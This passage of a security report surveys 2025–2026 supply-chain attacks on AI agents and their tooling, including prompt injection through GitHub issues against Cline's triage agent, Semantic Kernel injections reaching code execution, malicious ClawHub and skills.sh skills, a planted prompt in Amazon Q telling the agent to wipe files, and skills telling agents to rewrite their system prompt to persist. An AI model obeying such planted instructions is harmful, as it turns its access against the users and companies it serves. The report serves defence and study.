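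The repositories also contained certificates for signing OpenAI's apps. Operating systems use these certificates to check which company an app comes from, so a thief could use one to make a fake ChatGPT app look genuine. OpenAI says its signing keys for Windows, macOS, iOS and Android were "impacted", but does not say whether the attackers copied them. It found no malicious software signed with them and decided to replace them all. Mac users had until 12 June to update their OpenAI apps.

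OpenAI arranged to block new notarisation with the old Mac certificate rather than revoke it immediately, because revoking it could have stopped people from installing or opening genuine apps. Notarisation is Apple's check on Mac apps, and by default macOS blocks apps that lack it. This protected users from a fake app unless they overrode the warning.

OpenAI was already introducing protections against this kind of attack. It had sped up the work after a March 2026 incident in which attackers poisoned Axios, an npm package for sending web requests. The new controls included a cooldown for new packages and software that checks where packages come from. They had not yet reached the two infected devices, but OpenAI states that the updated settings would have prevented the download. The cooldown, rather than the origin check, would probably have blocked it, because the TanStack releases had valid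 attestations and could have passed that check.

### Cline, February 2026

Three months before the TanStack attack, attackers reached the release process of Cline, an open-source coding agent, through prompt injection against another AI agent. Cline's maintainers used that agent to sort GitHub issues, the bug reports and requests that anyone with an account can post. The agent read each issue and could run commands in Cline's build pipeline, so an attacker could target the pipeline by putting instructions in an issue.

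The job that sorted issues was not supposed to publish anything, but it shared a cache with the release process, so attackers could use it to reach the credentials for publishing Cline. They then published an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool, which installed a second agent, OpenClaw, on users' machines. OpenClaw is a real product, not malware, but the users had not chosen to give it access to their computers.

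Trusted Publishing would have removed the stored publishing token that Cline's attackers used, but it would not have been enough by itself. The TanStack attackers also went through a shared cache, and they needed no stored token. Cline's maintainers would also have had to separate the agent's job from the release process. An agent that reads messages from strangers should not be able to change files that a release job later runs.

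npm has since blocked a more direct version of this attack. It no longer accepts identity tokens from workflows that start when someone comments on an issue, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026). It already refused tokens from workflows started by pull_request_target. Neither rule stops an attack through a shared cache, because the token then comes from an ordinary release job.

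### Abandoned repository names on npm

The security company Bloom Security found a way to publish new versions of other people's packages without running any code in their pipelines. The method affected more than 1,500 npm packages, with over a million monthly downloads in total but only several hundred on average. Most were therefore obscure, but a malicious version of any of them could have run code on the machines that installed it.

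The flaw was in how npm recorded a trusted repository. GitHub gives each repository a name, which includes the owner's name, and a permanent number. If the owner renames or transfers the repository, someone else may be able to take the old name. GitHub's identity tokens contain both the name and the number, but npm checked only the name until the repository had published its first version of the package.

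If a maintainer registers a repository for Trusted Publishing, never publishes from it, and later renames it, an attacker could create a new repository under the old name and add a workflow file with the expected filename. GitHub would issue a genuine identity token for the attacker's repository, and npm would accept it because the name matched. Bloom successfully tested the whole attack on a package and repositories it controlled. The release had a valid attestation, which named the attacker's repository.

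When an owner renames or deletes an account, GitHub withholds the old names of repositories that people copied more than 100 times in the preceding week, which protects popular projects. Bloom says it counted only packages whose repository names were available to claim.

Bloom reported the flaw to GitHub, which owns npm, on 6 June 2026, and GitHub confirmed it three days later. GitHub announced a fix on 2 October. A new Trusted Publishing entry now expires after 48 hours unless the maintainer uses it to publish. The first successful release ties the entry to the repository's permanent identity, so a later owner of the same name cannot use it. GitHub did not tell Zorz whether it had also applied this tie to entries already in use before the change.

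Nobody knows whether criminals exploited the flaw. Adebayo (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers*, reports that Bloom stopped a customer's AI agent from installing one of the packages left open to takeover. The case is evidence that agents install such packages, but Adebayo does not report that anyone had taken this one over.

Bloom estimates that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical computer and close to 350 on a developer's machine, not counting transitive dependencies. Bloom bases the estimate on dozens of organisations it monitors, which may use agents more than most companies do. If the estimate is roughly right, the retailer's two engineers could not realistically review every package their coding agent chose.

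### Microsoft's agent-framework package, 17 November 2026

In November attackers published malicious versions of agent-framework, a Python package from Microsoft for building AI agents. It is a metapackage, which contains little code of its own and mainly installs related packages.

The first malicious version, 1.26.1, appeared on PyPI at 20:35 UTC on 17 November. The security company SafeDep flagged it 22 minutes later, and PyPI stopped offering it. At 21:08, the attacker published version 1.26.2 with the same credential stealer under different file names, so anyone who searched a machine only for the first version's files would have missed it. PyPI had removed this version too by about 21:30, according to *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised* (Read, 2026), an analysis for the security company Wiz.

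Both versions used the startup-file technique from the LiteLLM attack, but their code was harder to notice. It ran in the background while the original program continued, its files looked like part of a diagnostic tool, and it did not cause the kind of crash that had exposed the LiteLLM attack.

The malware collected passwords and keys from files and from the settings of other running programs, and it also requested new credentials. Programs in Microsoft's Azure cloud can get short-lived access tokens from a local service, so companies don't have to store passwords in those programs. The malware requested tokens from this service for 12 kinds of resource, including file storage, AI services and Key Vault, where companies keep secrets. It made a similar request to Azure DevOps, Microsoft's system for build pipelines.

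Version 1.26.2 added requests for GitHub identity tokens. Many companies let a GitHub workflow exchange such a token for access to their Azure account. If the retailer did this, the malware could obtain access by making the same request as the retailer's deployment program, even if the pipeline contained no Azure password. The attacker would have to use the resulting token before it expired, while keys copied from files could work for much longer.

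### At most 50 captured submissions

The malware sent the stolen data to webhook.site, a public service that developers use to inspect web requests. The attacker used its free version, which accepts at most 100 requests per address. Wiz confirmed that the attacker's address had captured no more than 50 requests.

Those 50 submissions may have come from fewer than 50 environments, because an infected environment could send data each time Python started. The package normally has about 41,000 downloads a week, or roughly 240 an hour. The exposure lasted less than an hour, so it probably led to a few hundred downloads at most, far fewer than in the LiteLLM attack.

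Even so, one submission from a company's main build pipeline might contain enough information to reach many of its systems. The malware could read settings from up to 300 running programs and copy up to 60 credential files, or 80 in the second version.

### Microsoft has not confirmed a cause

Microsoft published its own account eight days after the attack. In *Microsoft Agent Framework repository update*, Taylor (2026), a product architect at Microsoft, confirms that someone uploaded both versions without authorisation and that the malicious code was not in the project's GitHub repository, but does not give a cause. Microsoft closed the repository as a precaution, and on 1 December Le Monde Informatique's *Microsoft Agent Framework* (2026) reported that Microsoft had not set a date for reopening it.

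The attacker appears to have uploaded the files directly to PyPI. Microsoft's normal releases consisted of an installable package and a source code archive, but the malicious versions had only the installable package. The GitHub repository also had no matching release.

SafeDep's *Microsoft agent-framework Compromised Twice on PyPI* (2026) identifies a likely route. PyPI listed two maintainers for the package, Microsoft's own account and vibiret, an account created on the day of the attack. Vibiret is an obvious suspect because it had permission to publish, but PyPI does not publicly show which account uploaded a file. SafeDep also could not establish how vibiret got this permission. The attacker may have broken into Microsoft's account first and added vibiret to keep access, but nobody has confirmed this.

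The new account also put at risk people who had avoided both malicious versions. On 18 November it could still publish new versions of five related packages. Installing agent-framework also installs four of them, and agent-framework 1.26.0 accepts any version of those four below 2.0, so a new installation would have fetched a malicious update to any of them. SafeDep found no new releases of the five packages.

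Microsoft later advised customers to pin agent-framework to 1.26.0, or to pin the exact related packages they need. Pinning only agent-framework would leave the four packages free to change. A lock file with hashes would pin them too. Taylor does not mention the vibiret account or whether Microsoft had removed its access.

Microsoft was not using provenance attestations for this package, so the agent-framework attacker did not have to defeat them. Even the legitimate version 1.26.0 had none, so their absence from the malicious versions was not a warning sign. Attackers had also used a stolen token to publish malicious versions of another Microsoft package, durabletask, in May. SafeDep and Wiz found no link between the two incidents.

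### What a provenance attestation can and cannot prove

A valid attestation proves where a release was built, provided the pipeline controlled the signing identity. It cannot prove that the build ran only the code the maintainers intended.

A stolen identity token makes even the build location less certain. The signing service checks the token but cannot verify that the program presenting it is the maintainer's. VentureBeat reports that signatures made with stolen identity tokens pass automated verification. A valid signature is then evidence that someone, in the TanStack case the attacker, had access to the pipeline's identity.

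Borecraft describes the TanStack attestations as meeting Build Level 3 of SLSA, a standard for the security of software builds. At that level, one build should not be able to insert false files into a cache that another build uses. The TanStack attackers did this, so the pipeline did not provide the protection that Level 3 calls for. Checking the signature could not reveal the problem, because the fault was in how the pipeline's jobs were arranged.

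A tool that accepted releases only from a package's usual repository could have rejected the one in Bloom's attack, because its attestation named a different repository. It would not have stopped the malicious TanStack versions, which named the correct repository and workflow. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports a later case, in which CloudSEK linked a September campaign to another compromised npm package with valid provenance.

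Attestations still help against an attacker who has a publishing token but no access to the pipeline, because the attacker can upload a file to the registry but cannot produce a valid attestation from the project's own workflow. Attestations would have made the direct uploads of LiteLLM and agent-framework detectable if the projects' earlier releases had carried them and users' tools had required them.

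Detecting a compromised build requires a check outside the build. VentureBeat recommends that a second person approve each release of any package with more than 10,000 weekly downloads. Under that rule, the TanStack attackers would have needed a maintainer to approve 84 releases that nobody on the project had planned.

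## Known vulnerabilities in dependencies and when an agent can be made to trigger them

A release can come from the right maintainer and carry a valid attestation but still contain an unintentional vulnerability. Scanners check a program's components against public lists of known vulnerabilities. An alert means that a vulnerable version is present, but an attacker may have no way to exploit it.

A flaw is reachable if an attacker's input can get to the faulty function in a form that triggers it. In an agent, the attacker can plant that input in the text of an email or web page. The model then copies part of the text into the arguments of a tool call, and the tool passes those arguments to the faulty function.

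### From a hotel search to running code

Microsoft (2026) showed how an agent could be made to trigger a vulnerability in Semantic Kernel, its own framework for building agents. Its researchers built an agent that finds hotels. When a user asked for hotels in Paris, the model called the search tool with "Paris" as the city. Semantic Kernel inserted the city into a line of Python code and ran that line to filter the hotels. If the "city" was a specially written piece of text, Python ran part of it as code.

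Semantic Kernel's developers had foreseen this danger and blocked a list of risky terms. The researchers bypassed the list with terms that were not on it, and a single prompt opened the calculator on the computer running the agent. An attacker could have started a more harmful program the same way.

The attack worked only if the attacker could influence what the agent read. The agent also had to use a Python release of Semantic Kernel older than 1.39.4 and search its data through one particular storage component with default settings. An agent using the same release with different storage would set off the same scanner alert, but this attack would fail against it.

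Microsoft found another flaw in the .NET version of Semantic Kernel. The framework can run code in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the main computer. Its developers had mistakenly given the model access to a helper function that copies files out of the sandbox to any location. Injected instructions could make the agent write a program in the sandbox and copy it to the Windows Startup folder, whose programs run when a user signs in. The developers fixed this mainly by removing the function from the model's list of tools.

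### Old package versions in ClawHub skills

Li and colleagues measured how often agents can reach such flaws in skills by honest authors. They collected all 48,682 skills on ClawHub in March 2026 and screened them with automatic tools. One researcher then reviewed all 3,428 cases flagged by the four main detectors, and another checked samples. The team also tested some of the flagged skills in a sandbox and with a live agent.

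The dependency scanner could determine exact package versions for only 3,128 skills, because most skills declare no dependencies. Of these, 1,555 (49.6%) used a version with a known CVE, which is 3.2% of the whole registry.

In 78.3% of the 1,555 skills, at least one CVE was already public when the author published the skill. These flaws had been public for a median of 676 days, and a fixed version nearly always existed. Some authors had not named an exact version of a dependency, so the scanner chose one. When Li and colleagues counted only versions that authors had pinned, the share fell to 57.1%.

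Many of the vulnerable dependencies come from careless copying. Five skill authors had saved a list of every Python package on a computer and published it as their skills' requirements. These lists account for 85.8% of the Python dependencies pinned to an exact vulnerable version, and one author copied the same 127-line list into 40 skills. Six months later, skill authors had upgraded or removed the vulnerable dependency in only 1.7% of cases, although 55% of the affected skills had received some update.

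### Why agents could reach so few of them

A skill that lists every package on its author's computer will never use most of them. Only 24% of the matches between a skill and a CVE involved a package that the skill loads when it runs. Agent input could reach the vulnerable function in 47 of the 1,555 skills, or 3.0%.

Most of these 47 skills were at risk of only minor harm. Three flaws accounted for 28 of them. One leaks a password only if a particular file exists on the machine, and the other two crash or freeze the program. Only five skills had a reachable flaw of the more dangerous types, which include flaws that let an attacker run code.

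The 3.0% figure applies to an attacker who can only plant content for the agent to read. One of the tested skills used a flawed version of aiohttp, a package for web clients and servers. A remote visitor could use that flaw to disable a server, but content passed to the skill could not trigger it. The low figure is therefore weak evidence about the risk to agent software that runs as a server on the internet.

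### Flaws in the skills' own code

Li and colleagues ran harmless test attacks directly against 40 flagged cases in the sandbox. The attacks worked on 21 of 22 flaws in the skills' own code and on none of 14 vulnerable dependencies. A skill's own code receives the agent's arguments first, and those arguments may never reach a faulty function deep in a package. The researchers chose the cases partly to cover different kinds of flaw, so 21 of 22 is not an estimate for the whole registry. Their manual review confirmed exploitable paths in the code of 315 of the 848 skills that the tools had flagged.

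One of these skills finds the chapters in an e-book. It sends excerpts to a language model, asks the model to write a short program, and runs whatever the model returns. An attacker could hide an instruction in the book so that the program also steals the user's keys. A dependency scanner would miss this flaw because it is in the skill itself and isn't on any public list of vulnerabilities.

An agent reads a skill's instruction file whenever it uses the skill and may carry out the commands in it. Li and colleagues estimate that 910 skills have risky installation commands in this file, such as one that downloads a script and runs it before anyone has read it, compared with about 40 that have such commands in their separate installer. They also confirmed 22 skills that print a password or key. The printed text goes back to the model, where a later prompt injection could extract it.

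### Tests with a live agent

For the live test, the researchers drew 200 skills at random from those flagged for possible flaws in their own code, then planted instructions in content that the agent had to process. The agent ran the attacker's payload in 97 cases (48.5%), but the skill was usually not the cause.

The agent started each skill by passing a command to a shell, a program that interprets typed commands. Before running a command, a shell can run another command embedded in it and insert the output. In 95 of the 97 cases, the agent copied the attacker's text into the command in a form that the shell executed, so the payload ran before the skill did. Of the 97 skills, 56 had no confirmed flaw.

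Li and colleagues then repeated the 97 attacks. The payload ran in 92 cases when the agent used the shell. Replacing the shell with a tool that starts programs directly cut this to 10, without any changes to the skills. All 10 involved skills with a confirmed flaw.

The 48.5% figure does not apply to ClawHub as a whole, because the 200 came only from skills the tools had already flagged. The agent also used gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. In a short pilot, the larger gpt-4o refused values that were recognisably code but let through values that looked like ordinary arguments. Models from late 2026, which the study did not test, may refuse more.

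### Servers that attackers can reach directly

Attackers have exploited several flaws in agent software without prompt injection, by sending requests to servers that companies had left open to the internet.

Langflow is an open-source program for building agents in a visual editor. One of its web addresses let visitors run public workflows without logging in. Visitors could also submit new workflow definitions there, and the server would execute any Python code in them. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) dates the public advisory to 20:05 UTC on 17 March 2026 and the first attack to 16:04 the next day. Nobody had published working attack code by then, but the advisory contained enough detail to write some.

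Sysdig, a security company, recorded these attacks on decoy servers it had set up within hours of the advisory. One attacker copied a decoy's environment variables and searched for files containing passwords. A real Langflow server often holds keys for AI providers, databases and cloud accounts. The decoys show how quickly attacks began, but not how many companies lost data. Other servers may have been attacked earlier.

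Attacks on Marimo, a tool for writing and running Python in a browser, began even sooner. Marimo is not an agent framework, but its servers hold similar credentials. Its developers had forgotten to require a login for a built-in command terminal. Sysdig's *Marimo OSS Python Notebook RCE* (2026) describes an attacker who reached a decoy 9 hours and 41 minutes after the advisory. Once the attacker returned to look for credentials, stealing them took less than three minutes.

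LiteLLM also had an accidental flaw. Its gateway inserted the caller's key directly into a database query, so a caller without a valid key could send text that the database treated as a command (Paganini, 2026, *CVE-2026-42208*). The Hacker News (2026) reports that attackers targeted tables of stored credentials and made their first attempt about 26 hours after the advisory entered GitHub's database. Paganini gives 36 hours from disclosure, possibly counting from an earlier moment.

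The flaw affected versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6, according to LiteLLM. That range includes 1.83.0, the clean version released after the March attack, so companies that had moved to it to escape the malware had to update again. The fix came out on 19 April, a week before the first recorded attack on the flaw. Even a company with a three-day cooldown on new releases could have installed it in time.

Flowise, another visual tool for building agents, had a flaw that made the part connecting to tool servers run configuration text as code. SecurityWeek reports that an attacker needed only an API token, and that Flowise fixed the flaw in September 2025. The security company VulnCheck saw the first attacks in April 2026, all from one internet address. It counted 12,000 to 15,000 Flowise servers on the public internet, according to Security Affairs' *Attackers exploit critical Flowise flaw CVE-2025-59528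 for remote code execution*, but did not say how many still ran a vulnerable version.

| Software | Flaw made public | First recorded attack | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marimo | 8 April 2026 | 9 April 2026 | 9 hours 41 minutes |
| Langflow | 17 March 2026 | 18 March 2026 | 19 hours 59 minutes |
| LiteLLM | 25 April 2026 | 26 April 2026 | 26 or 36 hours |
| Flowise | 22 September 2025 | April 2026 | More than six months |

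The date for Flowise comes from the vulnerability database GCVE (2025). Flowise's flaw had the maximum severity score of 10, yet the recorded attacks on it came much later than those on Marimo, whose flaw scored 9.3. A severity score estimates how much harm a flaw could do and how easily, so it is a poor guide to when attacks will start.

Langflow's users have had to update repeatedly. In late October its maker, IBM, announced two more flaws that attackers can exploit without an account, both rated 9.8 and present in every version from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Langflow*. The same announcement covered a flaw that someone with an ordinary account can exploit through a model, by getting Langflow's built-in assistant to write and submit code that contains system commands.

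### A medium-rated flaw in a LiteLLM dependency

A case involving LiteLLM shows the danger of ignoring most dependency alerts, which the ClawHub results might tempt a company to do. LiteLLM had a flaw that let a logged-in user run commands on the gateway's server. It depends on Starlette, a package for building web services, which had a flaw in how it checked the address in a request. In *CVE-2026-42271 Chained with CVE-2026-48710*, researchers at the security company Horizon3.ai combined the two flaws, using Starlette's to skip the login, so a stranger could run commands on the server.

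The Starlette flaw had a medium severity score of 6.5. Penligent reports that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added it to its list of known exploited vulnerabilities on 2 September 2026. CISA had already listed the LiteLLM flaw in June. A company that sorted its alerts by score could have left the Starlette flaw until last, even though that flaw removed the main obstacle to an attack on the gateway.

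### Which alerts are urgent

An alert is urgent if strangers can send input to the vulnerable component and the flaw lets them run code or read credentials. An alert for the retailer's model gateway would be urgent if the gateway were open to the internet. An alert for the package that opens PDF receipts would also be urgent if a malformed file could make it run code, because a customer could attach such a file to an ordinary complaint and the agent would open it without any prompt injection.

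A CISA directive of 10 June 2026 uses similar criteria, ranking flaws by the exposure of the system, evidence of attacks, how easily attackers can automate exploitation, and what attackers gain. US federal agencies must fix the most dangerous flaws within three days and check for signs of a break-in, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Orders Agencies to Patch by Risk, Not Severity*. Some low-risk flaws can wait until the system's next major upgrade. The directive binds only these agencies, but CISA encourages others to follow it.

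Even three days would have been too long for an exposed Langflow or Marimo server. If engineers cannot update such a server at once, they should cut off public access or put a login in front of it. They should not wait for CISA to confirm attacks. CISA listed the Langflow flaw a week after the first attack, on 25 March according to SC Media's *Critical Langflow AI bug exploited within 20 hours added to CISA list*. It took two weeks to list the Marimo flaw, which had no CVE number when the attacks began, so a scanner that searches only for CVE numbers would have missed it.

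An alert can wait for the next routine update if the program never loads the package, or if outside content cannot reach the faulty function. A reachable flaw that can only freeze the support agent is less urgent than one that exposes its credentials. These judgements hold only for the current software, because a harmless flaw may become serious if the retailer's coding agent later adds a call to the faulty function.

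Checking reachability takes skilled work, and Li and colleagues spent about two person-months on their manual review. They also tried using a language model to confirm flaws in the skills' own code. Given the lines around each suspicious call, the model missed about one in ten real flaws, and 40% of the flaws it reported were false alarms. A company could use such a model to decide which alerts an engineer reads first, but should not let it dismiss alerts about exposed systems without an engineer's review.

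Updating closes a flaw but does not undo an earlier theft. Microsoft advises companies to check for suspicious activity throughout the period when they ran a vulnerable version. CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) describes another flaw in Langflow that let strangers read the secret key that signs login tokens. Between 19 and 31 August, 275 internet addresses sent requests that matched the attack. An attacker who copied the key could still forge logins after the update, so the company also has to replace the key.

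## Skills, extensions and tool servers that turn malicious through an update

The flawed ClawHub skills resulted from honest mistakes. Other developers publish skills, editor extensions and tool servers to steal from their users. Some of them first release a useful add-on, often a copy of a real product, and make it malicious after people have installed it, either by releasing a new version or by changing a web page that the add-on refers to. The add-on then collects data through the agent's existing access until someone notices.

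### Instructions as part of the product

When an agent uses a skill, it loads the skill's instructions into its context, the text that the model works from. It may then run the skill's scripts or call other tools with the agent's privileges. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) distinguishes two ways to make a skill malicious. An attacker can put harmful code in the scripts or harmful directions in the instructions for the agent to follow.

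An agent acts on the sentences in a skill, whereas no program acts on the sentences in a package's manual. If someone added a line to the retailer's warranty skill telling the agent to send each customer's order history to an outside address, a virus scanner would find no malware, but the agent might still send the data. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that a malicious skill works through the agent's own logged-in sessions, so it does not need to exploit a flaw.

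The text can also target the user. Trend Micro describes skills that make the agent present a fake setup requirement, after which a dialogue box asks for the user's password. People may be more willing to comply when the request appears to come from their own assistant.

### postmark-mcp, September 2025

The first known malicious tool server was postmark-mcp, an npm package that let agents send email through a service called Postmark. According to Koi, the security company that discovered the attack, the publisher copied the code of Postmark's real tool server and released 15 versions that worked properly. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to the attacker. Postmark had not published its own tool server on npm, so anyone who looked for it there found only the imitation.

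This attack used ordinary code rather than instructions, and the agent could not have noticed it. The model supplied the recipient, subject and text, and the server then added the extra address. Snyk's *Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails* reproduces the code, which returned only the recipient, the subject and confirmation that the email had been sent. If the retailer had used this server, the attacker would have received a copy of every refund confirmation, while the customer and the agent saw a normal email.

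Koi put downloads at 1,500 a week, assumed that a fifth were in active use, and estimated that about 300 organisations were losing 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. Koi presented this as a guess, and the download rate behind it is doubtful. The Hacker News (2025) reports 1,643 downloads in total, and the package was on npm for about ten days at most. Snyk dates the first version to 15 September and the last to 17 September, and found the package gone by 25 September. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* also dates version 1.0.16 to 17 September. The attacker therefore spent about two days building trust, although in the pattern Koi describes, a tool stays legitimate for months.

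The publisher deleted the package after Koi asked about it. That prevented new downloads, but installed copies kept forwarding email until users removed them.

### The Amazon Q extension, July 2025

Two months earlier, an attacker had altered a genuine product, Amazon Q Developer. Programmers can install this coding agent as an extension to the editor Visual Studio Code, and TechRadar's *Amazon's AI coding agent was hacked* reports nearly one million installs.

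On 13 July 2025 someone proposed a 67-line change to the Amazon Q extension's public code. Koi reports that it looked like a routine bug fix, but it made the build process download a replacement file from the attacker. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that the build system held a GitHub token with excessive permissions, which let the attacker add code to the repository, and that the release process then included this code automatically. According to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025), Amazon published the result as version 1.84.0 on 17 July, so users received it as a normal update.

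The harmful part was a plain-English prompt instructing the coding agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources, as 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* first reported. AWS found that a syntax error had stopped the code from running. It replaced the token, withdrew version 1.84.0 and released a clean version, 1.85.0. The hacker told 404 Media that they wanted to expose Amazon's "security theater" and could have used the same access to do much more damage. The claim about greater damage is credible, since the hacker had already got unauthorised code into an official release.

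A similar attack in September 2026 was designed to steal data through MemTensor's OpenClaw plugin, which gives agents long-term memory. ClawBeat's *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026) reports that attackers took publishing tokens from MemTensor's release pipelines and published three malicious versions of the plugin. The malware ran when the agent's gateway started or when the agent recalled a memory, and it collected cloud keys and publishing tokens.

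### Malicious skills on ClawHub, early 2026

ClawHub is the skill registry for OpenClaw, the agent that Cline's attackers installed on users' machines. In early 2026 Koi audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and found 341 malicious ones. It attributed 335 of them to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc.

The attackers chose subjects that would attract many users or wealthy ones. They offered 111 cryptocurrency tools and 57 YouTube tools, and gave another 29 skills names resembling ClawHub's own. The documentation looked professional but told users to install another program first. On Windows, this program came in a password-protected archive, which automatic virus scanners cannot inspect. On a Mac, users had to paste in a command that downloaded Atomic Stealer, a program sold to criminals for $500 to $1,000 a month. Atomic Stealer copies saved passwords, browser data, private files and cryptocurrency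 wallets.

The other six skills used different methods. Two had working search functions, but one harmful line among hundreds of legitimate ones gave the attacker control of the computer when the user ran a search. Another, disguised as a weather tool, sent the agent's file of keys to webhook.site, a public service that the agent-framework attacker also used in November.

Koi reports no clean earlier versions of the ClawHavoc skills, so most were probably malicious from the start. The attackers could still change what the skills did without publishing an update, because the harmful program came from a server they controlled.

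Koi kept scanning ClawHub as it grew, and by 16 February it had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. Snyk (2026) had reported 76 confirmed cases on 5 February. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites a larger study of several registries that found 157, counting only skills whose malicious behaviour the researchers had confirmed.

| Count | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, first count | 2,857 | 341 | 11.9% |
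| Snyk, 5 February 2026 | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% |
| Koi, 16 February 2026 | More than 10,700 | 824 | Under 8% |
| Study cited in *SKILLLITE* | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |

Snyk's figure is a minimum because the team had no time to review every skill its tools had flagged, according to the *Technical Report* (2026) on the same 76 cases. Unit 42 also cites Bitdefender's early estimate that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it had analysed were malicious. Cisco's estimate, quoted in *SKILLLITE*, is "roughly 20%" of the registry, or more than 800 skills. The number matches Koi's second count, but the percentage does not. 800 skills would be 20% of a registry of about 4,000, so Cisco may have divided a later count by an earlier registry size.

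None of these counts gives the number of separate attacks. One attacker can upload the same skill dozens of times under slightly different names, and the *Technical Report* counts each copy. *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and concluded that they came mostly from a few large campaigns. Most were familiar supply-chain attacks carried over to skills. A few made lasting changes to the agent, so that each later session fetched and ran the attacker's code even if the user never used the skill again.

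### Cloned skills on skills.sh, July 2026

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes skills that were clean when people began to install them. Zenity, which sells security for agents, presented the case at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. The skills were on skills.sh, a registry run by the cloud company Vercel, and targeted users of the AI tool Paperclip.

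On 2 July the attacker created a GitHub organisation with a name similar to Paperclip's and copied the project's entire repository, including its skills. By 5 July the copied skills were on skills.sh, still unchanged, and one already had 2,264 installs. On 11 July the attacker added a malicious setup guide to seven places in the repository. The skills were eighth on the registry's trending list that day. Each listing kept its name and install count when the files changed, so the clean version's popularity made the malicious version look trustworthy.

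The attacker also hid the harmful instructions where a reviewer who read only a skill's main file would not have found them. Skill authors often divide their instructions among several files so that the agent loads only what it needs. In these skills, the main files described legitimate tasks and sent the agent to the setup guide only if Paperclip was not available. The guide presented the download of a program from the attacker's server as part of the official installation. Some of the skills contained no harmful command and only referred the agent to another skill that led to the guide.

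On a Mac or Linux computer, the downloaded program checked 127 locations for passwords, cloud keys, publishing tokens and other credentials. It sent whatever it found to the attacker's server.

The same attacker published two PyPI packages with a similar credential stealer on 13 and 20 July. Security researchers caught the first in under two hours and the second within an hour. The second was published through Trusted Publishing, which in this case confirmed only that it came from the attacker's own pipeline. The skills remained malicious for about three weeks, until Zenity reported them. Vercel and GitHub then removed them within 12 hours. The difference suggests that far more people were checking new packages on PyPI than changed skills on skills.sh, although one attacker's experience is not enough to show which registry is safer.

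Zenity found other dangerous skills. The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale* describes one that told the agent to rewrite its system prompt, the standing instructions it receives at the start of each session, so that it would reinstall the skill if the user deleted it. Zenity also found hundreds of empty package names that someone appeared to have reserved for later attacks. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* notes that removing a skill from the registry does not remove installed copies, so users had to delete those themselves.

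### What 1.7 million installs means

By 2 August the Paperclip clones had more than 1.7 million installs combined. Zenity calculated this total by adding the counters of several skills from one repository, and the registry counts every installation. Zenity warns that the total is not a count of users and that it does not know how many victims there were. Individual skills had counters of nearly 300,000. If most users installed about six of the skills together, the total would represent roughly 300,000 installations of the group, including repeat installations by the same person or an automated system.

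Even that number would overestimate how many credentials were stolen, because it includes installs from before 11 July, and an agent that already had access to Paperclip had little reason to open the malicious guide. But the counter misses copies of the instructions in other repositories.

A malicious package with few downloads can still leak a lot of data. postmark-mcp had only 1,643 downloads, but each active copy could expose a company's entire outgoing email. Requests to the attacker's server are better evidence of theft than download counts. In the agent-framework attack, they indicated that at most 50 submissions were captured. Nobody has published an equivalent figure for the Paperclip clones.

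Island's *AgentBaiting* (2026) reports more than 14 million downloads from a network of about 7,600 malicious GitHub repositories. Just over 800 of them posed as skills or tool servers. The download count covers the whole network, so it does not show how many agents received a malicious add-on.

### Changing a page that the skill refers to

An attacker may be able to turn a skill malicious without updating it, by changing a web page that the skill tells agents to read. In June 2026 the security firm AIR built a harmless-looking skill that told agents to fetch further instructions from a web page. AIR got the skill into a popular marketplace and promoted it with an Instagram advertisement. After every scanner it tried had marked the skill safe, AIR changed the web page.

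In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) traces the skill through its public GitHub records and attributes the problem to timing. The scanner checks a skill when its author submits it, but the agent reads the linked page whenever it uses the skill. Pinning the skill to a content hash would not help either, because the text that changes is on the linked page rather than in the skill.

According to The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*, AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts. Only AIR has the data behind that figure, and it sells security products. The method would work as well even if the true number were much smaller.

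### An experiment with poisoned code examples

Models often refuse obviously harmful instructions. In April 2026, Qu, Deng and colleagues tested whether models would notice harmful steps hidden in the code examples and configuration templates of skill documentation (*Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems*). Coding agents tend to copy such examples. An agent given an ordinary task may therefore write and run similar code, including the harmful step, even though the skill never explicitly tells it to do anything harmful.

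The researchers used a language model to generate 1,070 test skills from 81 examples, covering 15 categories of attack. They tested the skills on eight combinations of four agent frameworks and five models. The attack got past the defences in 11.6% to 33.5% of cases, depending on the combination. Direct harmful instructions never succeeded in the best-defended setup.

The effect of the frameworks' own restrictions varied widely between models. When the researchers removed these restrictions, 219 attacks that had failed before succeeded with one model, but only five did with another. A company therefore cannot assume that a framework that is safe with one model will be equally safe with the next.

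Automatic analysis of the skills' code caught 90.7% of the attacks, and 2.5% got past both this analysis and the models' safety training. Even 2.5% could be a problem in a large registry, because an attacker can submit many variants and keep the ones that pass. Qu and colleagues reported their results to the makers of the frameworks, which led to four confirmed security issues and two fixes.

Qu and colleagues measured these success rates on the assumption that the agent had already loaded the poisoned skill. In practice, an attacker would first have to persuade someone to install it or get the agent to select it, so the rates don't show how likely a typical user is to suffer such an attack.

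### Skills with no harmful code

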